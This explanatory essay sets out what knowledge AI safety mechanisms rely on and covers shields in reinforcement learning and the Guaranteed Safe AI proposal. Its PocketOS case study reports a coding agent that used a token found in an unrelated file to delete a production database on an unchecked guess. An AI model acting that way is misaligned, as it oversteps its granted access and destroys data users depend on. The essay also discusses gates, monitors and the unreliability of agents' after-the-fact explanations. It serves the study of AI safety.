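# What a safety mechanism must know about the world it protects against

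## The kinds of knowledge a safety mechanism can rest on

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Most agents in use in 2026 are language models with access to software tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the task ends. A tool call is a single action on outside software, such as running a command or sending an email. A safety mechanism is anything that restricts, penalises or checks an agent's actions to prevent harm.

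Every safety mechanism relies on a person or program knowing what an action will do, which results count as harm, what the user has permitted, or what is happening inside the agent. Agents now work in places where that knowledge is patchy, including live company servers, and most of the harm they do there is mundane. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, sorted 199 reported agent incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

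### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS is a small company that provides software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, the live one that customers depend on. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day.

By his account, the coding tool Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers test changes. The agent hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. For that it needed an API token, a string that authorizes requests to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains,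 but it also authorized every other operation, including deletion. The agent sent one request, and Railway's server deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation, along with the production database and the backups stored on it.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours and the recovery at two days. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that Railway's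 chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after contacting Crane. PocketOS seems to have lost no data permanently, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes a restoration "apparently in full".

Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request was made and that the token was on the user's machine. Crane's post is the only source for how the agent got that far. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing narrower kinds, down to a single project and environment. He says this token had the widest access available, but concedes that the steps for creating a token made broad access the easy choice. He also reports, as Crane does not, that anyone who deleted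 a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since given the API the same delay.

### Four kinds of knowledge, and a fallback

Dynamics are how the world's state changes in response to actions. At PocketOS, the decisive facts were that this volume held production data and that the backups sat on the same volume. Railway had documented the second fact in *Backups*, which includes the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane quotes this sentence and calls it buried. Dynamics also include what someone can still undo. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but the deletion had cascaded through its records and made these backups look unavailable, so people overestimated the loss for two days.

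Even a perfect prediction that a call will erase a volume doesn't establish whether erasing it is harmful, because developers routinely delete volumes. To judge that, a safety mechanism needs knowledge of hazards, usually in the form of hazard labels, which mark a state, action or outcome as harmful. PocketOS had something close to a hazard label. According to the text the agent produced afterwards, its instructions forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request, so the deletion violated the intent of the rule but not its wording.

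An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much the label matters by itself. They rebuilt reported incidents offline, each next to a control that lacked only the hazard, and ran five current models on both. One rebuild copies a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The project's tests in this rebuild write to the live database, so running them, a normal step, wipes it. The models wiped the database in about half of the sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The team then added a note after each tool output. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of equal length that left out the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Most of the harm also remained when the note restated a rule or gave the fact without the consequence. An agent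 can apparently be given the relevant fact about the dynamics and still not treat it as a hazard.

Authorisation is what the user or owner has permitted the agent to do, and to which target. It is distinct from hazard, since an owner may order a ruinous deletion and an agent may make a harmless change that nobody wanted. Nobody had asked for the deletion at PocketOS, but Railway's check accepted possession of a working token as permission. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request as it would have treated one from a deployment script. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs the case from an insurer's point of view, locates the failure in authorisation, because instructions reportedly put production off limits but no technical barrier enforced them.

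*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a US government standard for access control to define what a mechanism must know to settle whether an agent has permission. The standard lists four things: who is acting, what the action is, which object it targets and in what environment. The study held the first fixed and varied how clearly an instruction conveyed the other three. Each of 69 routine operations tasks came in 32 wordings, and five combinations of model and agent software ran them with no human confirmation. Among the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8%, depending on the combination, hit a wrong target or did more than the task required. How clearly the instruction identified the object mattered most. When it named the object uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted had neither fault, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase like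 "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Placing the task on a shared or production system barely changed how often agents acted (64.0% of runs against 65.5%). Two of the three models were small, and stronger models may well hesitate more, but the pattern fits PocketOS, where a flagship model acted on a target it had not identified.

The agent's internal state differs from the other kinds of knowledge because it concerns the agent rather than the world around it. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had checked neither the volume's identity nor the documentation. A device that detected the guess beforehand could have stopped the call without knowing anything about volumes or backups. However, the reply is poor evidence that the agent guessed. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I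 was given'* points out that a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that agents tend to appease the user. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the computation that led to the action.

A designer needs a fifth thing, a safe fallback, which none of these four supplies. The fallback is what happens when a mechanism refuses an action: the agent does nothing, a backup controller takes over, or a person is asked. Doing nothing would have been fine at PocketOS, where a staging task would have waited until Monday. But stopping halfway through moving a database, or in a car at speed, can be worse than carrying on. Asking works only if someone is available and the question reaches them. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs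 inside its maker's own agent software and in 10.5% inside another program, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. Backups are also a fallback, for when everything before them has failed. Railway's guide to its Postgres databases now states that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume.

Existing mechanisms and proposals rely on different combinations of this knowledge. A shield, which blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden state, mainly needs knowledge of dynamics. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research proposal, requires a model of the world and a specification, which is a formal statement of what must never happen. Constrained reinforcement learning uses hazard knowledge in the form of a cost signal, while penalties for changing the world too much are meant to work without hazard labels and rely on dynamics. Asking a person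 before acting obtains authorisation from someone who can give it. Written rules on tool calls define hazards and permissions in advance, while authorisation classifiers infer from the conversation what the user has allowed. Other mechanisms monitor a model's written reasoning or its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) for information about its internal state.

### States, actions and rewards

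The usual notation for dynamics is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He et al., 2023), a survey of safety methods for agents that learn from reward, gives the standard form. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the world can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward scores each step for the task, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

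A toy version of the PocketOS case needs three states. In "stuck", the staging task has stalled and the database is intact. In "fixed", the task is done and the database is intact. In "lost", the database is gone. The episode ends when the agent reaches "fixed" or "lost". From "stuck", the agent can ask for the right credential or delete the volume. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching "fixed" and 0 otherwise. The probabilities below are invented.

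| Action in "stuck" | True dynamics | Dynamics as the agent guesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | fixed 0.9, stuck 0.1 | fixed 0.9, stuck 0.1 |
| Delete | lost 1.0 | fixed 1.0 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of a policy that always asks is $V = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times V$, or about 0.989. Deletion is worth 1 under the guessed dynamics, so a reward-maximising agent deletes, even though deletion is worth 0 under the true dynamics.

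A hazard label is usually implemented as a cost, a number that records harm separately from reward, with a limit on a policy's expected cost. Suppose entering "lost" has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0. This labels the right state as harmful, but it changes nothing for an agent with the guessed dynamics, because under those dynamics deletion never leads to "lost". An agent with accurate dynamics but no cost can also fail. Suppose nobody answers its questions and deletion has a 1% chance of fixing the task. Asking then yields no reward, while deletion yields 0.01 on average, because a lost database and a stalled task both give a reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses deletion.

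The other two kinds of knowledge are harder to express in the notation. A permission that the user gave an hour ago can affect the next decision only if someone designs the state to record it. A policy also leaves out the agent's internal state. It specifies how often the agent takes each action but not why, so a lucky guess and a careful check can yield the same probabilities.

Theoretical safety methods differ in how much of the MDP they assume is known. Among those that Zhao and colleagues compare, some require complete equations for the dynamics, while others require only a simulator to query. Some start with a known cost function, and others learn one from experience. For a coding agent working on a company's servers, nobody has a list of the states, let alone the probabilities of moving between them.

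### Misses and false blocks

A gate is a check that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect. A monitor watches an agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activity and raises an alarm. The miss rate of either mechanism is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops.

In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues used to rebuild incidents, a model from a second vendor and a set of automatic checks accept or reject each rebuilt incident before any experiment runs on it. This gate screens test builds rather than an agent's actions, but the arithmetic is the same. A trial on 26 builds gave the following counts.

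| | Rejected | Accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 faulty builds | 8 | 0 | miss rate 0 of 8, or 0% |
| 18 sound builds | 11 | 7 | false-block rate 11 of 18, or 61% |

The gate's miss rate of zero is weak evidence that it works, because it rejected 19 of the 26 builds, and a gate that rejects everything also has a miss rate of zero. The rate is also based on only eight cases. By the standard (Wilson) formula, 0 misses out of 8 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 32%. The labels "faulty" and "sound" came from another AI agent that had read the builds. Nobody can compute either rate without some independent source of knowledge about which cases are harmful.

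Harmful actions are rare in use, so even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them harmful, and a gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. The gate stops 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly eleven of every twelve blocks are mistakes. Both rates also describe only the cases they were measured on. Either rate can change without warning under distribution shift, when the cases the mechanism handles in use differ from those.

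### Graceful degradation

Engineers say that a system degrades gracefully if it loses only some of its function when it loses a part. In a safety mechanism, the lost part is knowledge. Three tests make this idea precise enough to apply.

1. Does protection fall in proportion to what is missing? A mechanism that loses a tenth of its hazard labels should let through roughly another tenth of the harm. If it then lets through nearly all of it, one assumption was holding up the rest.
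2. Do errors lean towards blocking or towards allowing? The thing to look at is which rate climbs when the mechanism meets a case it knows nothing about, the false-block rate or the miss rate.
3. Can anyone tell that knowledge is missing? Some sign of the gap, such as a warning, a stated uncertainty or a run of odd refusals, should reach a person before the harm does.

Railway's token check, an ordinary piece of access control, fails all three tests. It established that the caller held a valid token, but it had no information that Crane meant this token for web domains. Without that information, it defaulted to allowing every operation in the account. Crane writes that nothing in the process of creating the token warned him how much authority it carried.

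The second and third tests are connected. Users tend to complain when a false block stalls their task, whereas a miss can go unnoticed until the damage shows. Leaning towards blocking therefore makes some errors easier to detect without extra monitoring, but users may switch the mechanism off. It also helps only where the fallback is safe.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in coding assistants, concludes that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely". Of their failures at fixing bugs, 65.1% reached level 4 or 5 on the study's scale of operational damage. Some of the damage was hard to see. One agent wasted $2,400 over six months by setting up an enterprise-tier database for 35 megabytes of data, a kind of configuration that passes every syntax check.

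## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward, and along the way it tries some that do damage. A shield stops it from trying them. Someone specifies what must never happen and writes a model of how the environment behaves. A program then computes which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks the rest. Unlike most safety mechanisms, shields come with mathematical proofs, but these proofs are about the model and apply to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate.

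### From a specification to a set of safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. A learning agent opens and closes the valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds to limit wear.

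The work starts with the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, in which $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step":

$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \\
&\wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big) \\
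&\wedge\; G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line requires that the tank never run dry or overflow. The middle line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and the bottom line requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds. The formula is a safety specification in the technical sense, meaning that any run that violates it does so at a definite moment and nothing later can undo the violation. A program can therefore translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and moves to an error state as soon as the violation occurs.

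Computing the shield also requires an abstraction, a simplified model of the dynamics with finitely many states. For the tank, the abstraction contains the limits on inflow and outflow but nothing about heating. It needs no probabilities because it only lists what can happen, but it must include everything the real tank might do.

Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a game with 602 states. On each turn, the environment chooses the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The controller loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. An algorithm for solving such a game starts with the set of all non-error states. It deletes every state in which the environment has a move that the controller cannot answer without leaving the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The controller can stay safe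 forever from any state that remains, whatever the environment does.

The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game inside that set. In the tank, this means intervening seconds before the level could become unsafe. The shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with nothing flowing out, would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time.

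At run time, the shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or check the agent's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The agent may also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. A safe action always exists because the shield keeps the game within the set of states that have one, so the method computes its own fallback. The shield does not depend on the agent's internal state and works the same way whether the agent is a lookup table or a neural network.

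Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification in every environment that conforms to the abstraction. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the abstraction allows it to lead to a violation that the agent could not prevent by anything it did next.

In one experiment, an agent learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block without hitting a wall, in a world of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car lay within 60 pixels of a wall, and the shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded agent, which was still crashing at the end of training.

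Another experiment used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers. The agent learned from images of the screen. The shield enforced two properties: the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. With the shield, the agent scored as well as it did without one and never violated either property. The shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator's state, not from the screen. Outside a simulator, someone has to measure these quantities, and the proof holds only if the measurements are right.

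### A limit on risk

Many environments offer no action with zero risk, and a shield that tolerated none would block nearly everything. Probabilistic shields tolerate a little, which means that they need to know how likely each outcome is as well as which outcomes are possible. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can:

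$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

Here $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest chance of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s'$. The shield allows actions whose risk is within a threshold, which in one example is 5% over the next 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer's software computes such shields and connects them to standard training programs. The user must supply the model and a function that translates what the agent observes into the model's states.

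The work of analysing every action in every state grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the environment. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids some of this work by analysing only the states the agent could reach in the near future. The analysis runs while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision. The paper tests the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

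A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. An agent that takes a 5% risk ten times has a 40% chance of at least one violation, even though a 5% threshold would allow every step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual probabilistic shields have this defect, and proves that no ordinary shield can fix it without blocking some safe policies.

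The proof rests on a small example. A coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door to certain disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent chooses the bad door in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. So the shield either blocks a safe policy or allows an unsafe one.

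### One crash in fifty trials

All of this assumes the transition probabilities are known. Usually someone has to estimate them from trials, and the obvious estimate is the observed frequency of each transition.

Suppose the risk of a crash may not exceed 5%. An action has a true risk of 8% but crashes only once in 50 trials. A shield that relies on the observed frequency of 2% will allow it. An action with this true risk crashes at most twice in 50 trials about 23% of the time, and the estimate is then below 5%.

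A more careful shield asks how high the true risk could plausibly be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper bound that is too low in at most 5% of samples. With $k$ crashes in $n$ trials, the bound is

$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The square root is about 17 percentage points for 50 trials and about 1.7 for 5,000 trials. The table applies both methods to the action with a risk of 8% and to another with a true risk of 1%.

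| True risk | Trials | Crashes | Observed rate | Shield using the observed rate | Upper bound | Shield using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50 | 1 | 2% | allows | about 19% | blocks |
| 1% | 50 | 0 | 0% | allows | about 17% | blocks |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | allows | about 2.7% | allows |

The upper bound blocks the dangerous action. It also blocks an action that is well within the limit and had no failures in 50 trials, because that is too few trials to show that the action is safe. With more data, it is no longer blocked.

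The number of trials needed depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality needs 600 trials without a crash to certify a risk below 5%, while the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes the limits from the exact distribution of counts, needs only 59. A full model needs more trials because it contains many estimates, all of which must hold at once. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the permitted chance of error among all the transitions in the model. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, this widens the Hoeffding margin after 50 trials from 17 percentage points to 31.

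Brorholt and colleagues call a shield robust if it uses the worse end of the interval and optimistic if it uses the better end. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The researchers recompute the shield as the agent gathers experience. A robust shield relaxes only when it gets more data, but the agent cannot collect data on actions that the shield blocks. An optimistic shield avoids this problem by letting the agent take the risk and collect the data.

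The bottom row of the table has the same difficulty, because gathering its evidence took 50 crashes. Nobody would do that with a real car. In practice the trials come from a simulator or from old records, and a shield computed from a simulator also misses whatever the simulator leaves out.

### Robust shielding

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) limit the risk of the entire run and assume the worst case throughout the calculation. For each state and action, their model uses the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of all transition distributions compatible with the data, rather than a single distribution. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses the action and an imaginary opponent chooses the distribution from this set. A policy counts as safe only if its risk stays within the limit whatever the opponent chooses.

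The central calculation finds, for each state $s$, a number $\beta(s)$ that bounds the chance of a violation from there. It uses a worst-case version of the Bellman operator, the standard rule for working out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. If $s$ is already a violation, the result is 1. Otherwise it is

$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s) = \min_{a}\; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

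For each action, the opponent picks the most harmful distribution in the set. The agent then picks the action whose worst case is least harmful. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from zero, converges to the lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee. The shield can use any $\beta$ that the operator does not increase, because such a $\beta$ is never below that probability. If that probability exceeds the limit at the starting state, no shield can meet the limit.

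The shield also keeps a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed. The budget starts at the limit for the whole run. At each step the agent proposes an action, or a random mixture of actions, and a budget for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the proposal on two conditions. The budget for each next state $s'$ must be at least $\beta(s')$, so that the agent can stay within it. The average of the next budgets must not exceed the current budget, even under the opponent's worst distribution.

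In a hypothetical example, the limit on the probability of a violation is 5%. An action leads either to state A, from which the agent can avoid a violation, or to state B, from which the best policy still fails 20% of the time. Based on the data, the chance of reaching B is between 10% and 20%. The action's worst-case risk is therefore $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, and the shield allows it. State B gets a budget of 20%. The budget $v$ for state A must then satisfy $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times v \le 0.05$, so $v$ is at most 1.25%.

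If the shield had used a point estimate of 10% for the chance of reaching B, it would have given A a budget of 3.3%, since $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.033$ is also about 5%. If the true chance is 20%, an agent that uses its whole budget breaks the specification in 6.7% of runs, so an error in one probability is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound and optimal. Soundness means that every policy the shield accepts stays within the limit, for every choice of distributions from the sets. Optimality means that for every safe policy, the shield accepts one that earns the same reward. If $\beta$ is approximate, the accepted policy may earn less, but the theorem bounds the difference. When the shield works on a simplified model, optimality also requires that the history of simplified states and actions determine the history of real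 ones.

This result is consistent with that of Heck and colleagues, which they prove for shields that see only what the agent has done so far. In the two-room example, by contrast, the agent has to say before the coin lands which room gets the budget. It can claim 100% for the left room and nothing for the right, or the reverse, and the shield can accept either policy.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the sets from data using Clopper–Pearson intervals, chosen so that all of them contain the true probabilities at once with a specified confidence. A shield built this way is safe in the true environment with the same confidence, and the agent loses less reward to it as samples accumulate.

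They tested the method on three environments, each in two variants, with an overall confidence of 95%. The program drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for every pair of state and action. In Pacman, the agent collects coins on a map with 28 free cells while a ghost hunts it. The coins can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$ ways, about 268 million, but they do not affect safety. The shield's model therefore keeps only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which leaves 4,624 states. The chance of ever meeting the ghost may not exceed 5%, or 50% in a slippery variant where one move in ten does not go as intended. In a gridworld of 15 by 15 cells, the agent must avoid bombs with a probability of at least 50%. In the other variant, an agent that steps on a bomb must, with a probability of at least 99%, reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. The third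 environment is a media player that has to ration its use of a fast download mode.

The experiments compared four shields. One used the exact probabilities, one used point estimates, and two were robust. Only one of the robust shields was given the possible transitions in advance. Both robust shields met the safety threshold wherever the program could build them, but the shield with point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. In Pacman, for instance, it missed the threshold while the agent was earning high rewards, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

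When data were scarce, robustness reduced the agents' rewards and kept violations of the specification far below the limit. In slippery Pacman with few samples, the sets were so wide that the program could not construct a robust shield. With more samples, rewards came close to those under the shield with exact probabilities. Each measurement of safety used 15 episodes, so a single violation shifts the rate by almost 7 percentage points. Even averaged over three random seeds, this is a coarse check of a 5% limit, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measurements.

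### Returning to safety with a backup controller

A table of states does not suit a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics of such systems. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a prediction and a variance, which is larger where data are sparse.

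The shield uses a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region of states that this controller never leaves once inside. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the result of taking that action and then running the backup controller for a fixed number of steps. For each step, the model gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as the shield predicts that the backup controller can bring it back. Each step is allowed a small probability of failure, and these probabilities add up to the limit for the whole run.

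Goodall and Belardinelli describe the dynamics as unknown, but the method assumes a good deal about them:

- Someone supplies the backup controller and its invariant set, and the agent starts inside that set.
- The designer knows the size of the sensor noise and a bound on outside disturbances.
- The dynamics are smooth, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results.
- The model is well calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within a fixed multiple of the uncertainty it reports.
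- The predicted states follow a bell curve closely enough for the ellipsoids to be accurate.

Across ten simulated tasks, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1 at the end of training. However, it violated the constraints early in training, before the model was well calibrated. The model estimates its own uncertainty partly from the data, so with little data its error bars can presumably be too narrow. At that stage, missing knowledge makes this shield more permissive, whereas it makes the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues stricter.

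The other qualification concerns Hopper, a simulated robot that is supposed to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, though it never fell and collected the full bonus for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the backup controller and the small region for which it could be verified. The controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, which a designer facing an unknown system would not know.

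*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. Its method samples many plausible versions of the dynamics and requires the agent to respect the safety limit in all of them. The method assumes a bound on how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial model, and that at least one policy is safe in every version the bound permits.

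*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a shield that starts with no model of the environment and learns one from the agent's experience, grouping together situations that have turned out alike. The shield allows actions it has no record of, because blocking them would stop the agent from learning. In the paper's experiments, it made accidents during training much rarer, but it cannot guarantee that none will happen, and a new kind of accident has to happen once before the shield can block anything like it.

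### Too little data and a missing variable

A confidence bound estimates how far an observed frequency may lie from the true probability, but only for the states and hazards in the model. With less data, the intervals widen and a robust shield blocks more actions. People notice because the agent collects less reward or the program reports that no shield exists. If a variable is missing from the model, the intervals do not widen to reflect it, so people get no such warning.

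Suppose the action with a true risk of 1% is a robot turning at speed, and all 5,000 trials took place on a dry floor. On a wet floor the same turn crashes 30% of the time, but the model does not record whether the floor is wet. The shield therefore uses the same upper bound of 2.7% on every floor and allows the turn on a wet one. More dry trials would only lower the bound towards 1%. Including wet floors does not solve the problem either. If one trial in ten is wet, the overall crash rate is 3.9%, and after 50,000 trials the bound is about 4.5%. The larger sample makes the estimate of the overall rate more precise, but the shield still allows the turn on a wet floor, where the risk is 30%.

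The proofs by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that a model merges real states only if they have the same safety labels, available actions and possible transition probabilities. A model of Pacman that leaves out the coins meets this condition, but the proofs don't cover a model that leaves out the wetness of a floor. Whoever builds the model has to know which variables can be left out, because nobody can learn whether a variable matters from data that never recorded it.

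A related problem is that no number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note. One of their robust shields takes the list of possible transitions as given. The other assumes that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, and uses enough samples that each would almost certainly have appeared. Both shields can miss a disaster whose probability is below that minimum.

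A hazard can also be missing from the specification. The Pacman shield only prevents the agent from meeting the ghost. If the map also had a pit, the shield would let the agent walk into it, no matter how precisely the shield had estimated the ghost's movements.

A single wrong assumption can also remove all of the original shield's protection. Alshiekh and colleagues set up their game so that any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the controller. That is mathematically reasonable, since the shield is only guaranteed to work in environments that match the abstraction, but the game treats such a win as permanent. If the tank springs a leak and a reading contradicts the assumed limits on outflow, the shield enters a state in which every action counts as safe, and from then on it blocks nothing. Because such a reading proves that the abstraction is wrong, a designer could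 make it trigger a shutdown or a call to a person, though this would catch only the errors that show up in what the shield observes.

The direct remedy for a missing variable is to add it, but this makes the computation larger and works only for variables that someone has thought of. That limit is especially serious for proposals to model much of the world. In the PocketOS case, a shield would have needed a variable for what each storage volume held. Without it, the model would have treated deleting a disposable staging volume and deleting the production database as the same action in the same state. A long record of harmless deletions would then have produced a low risk estimate with a tight bound.

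## A proposal to model the world: Guaranteed Safe AI

Adding a missing variable to the model of a water tank is easy. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to model much larger parts of the world, so that very capable agents could also come with proofs of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this name to a family of methods that several groups were already pursuing. They start by arguing that testing has limits, since OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They then compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures became rare once engineers had a theory of why bridges stand.

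### Model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model predicts the effects of a given output from the agent. The safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the agent, or a single output, against both, and produces either a proof that the specification holds or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A shield is a small-scale version of this design, with a model and a specification written for one task.

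As with a shield, the agent can remain a black box. But the definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
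|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
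| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks supplying some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, using internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
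| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

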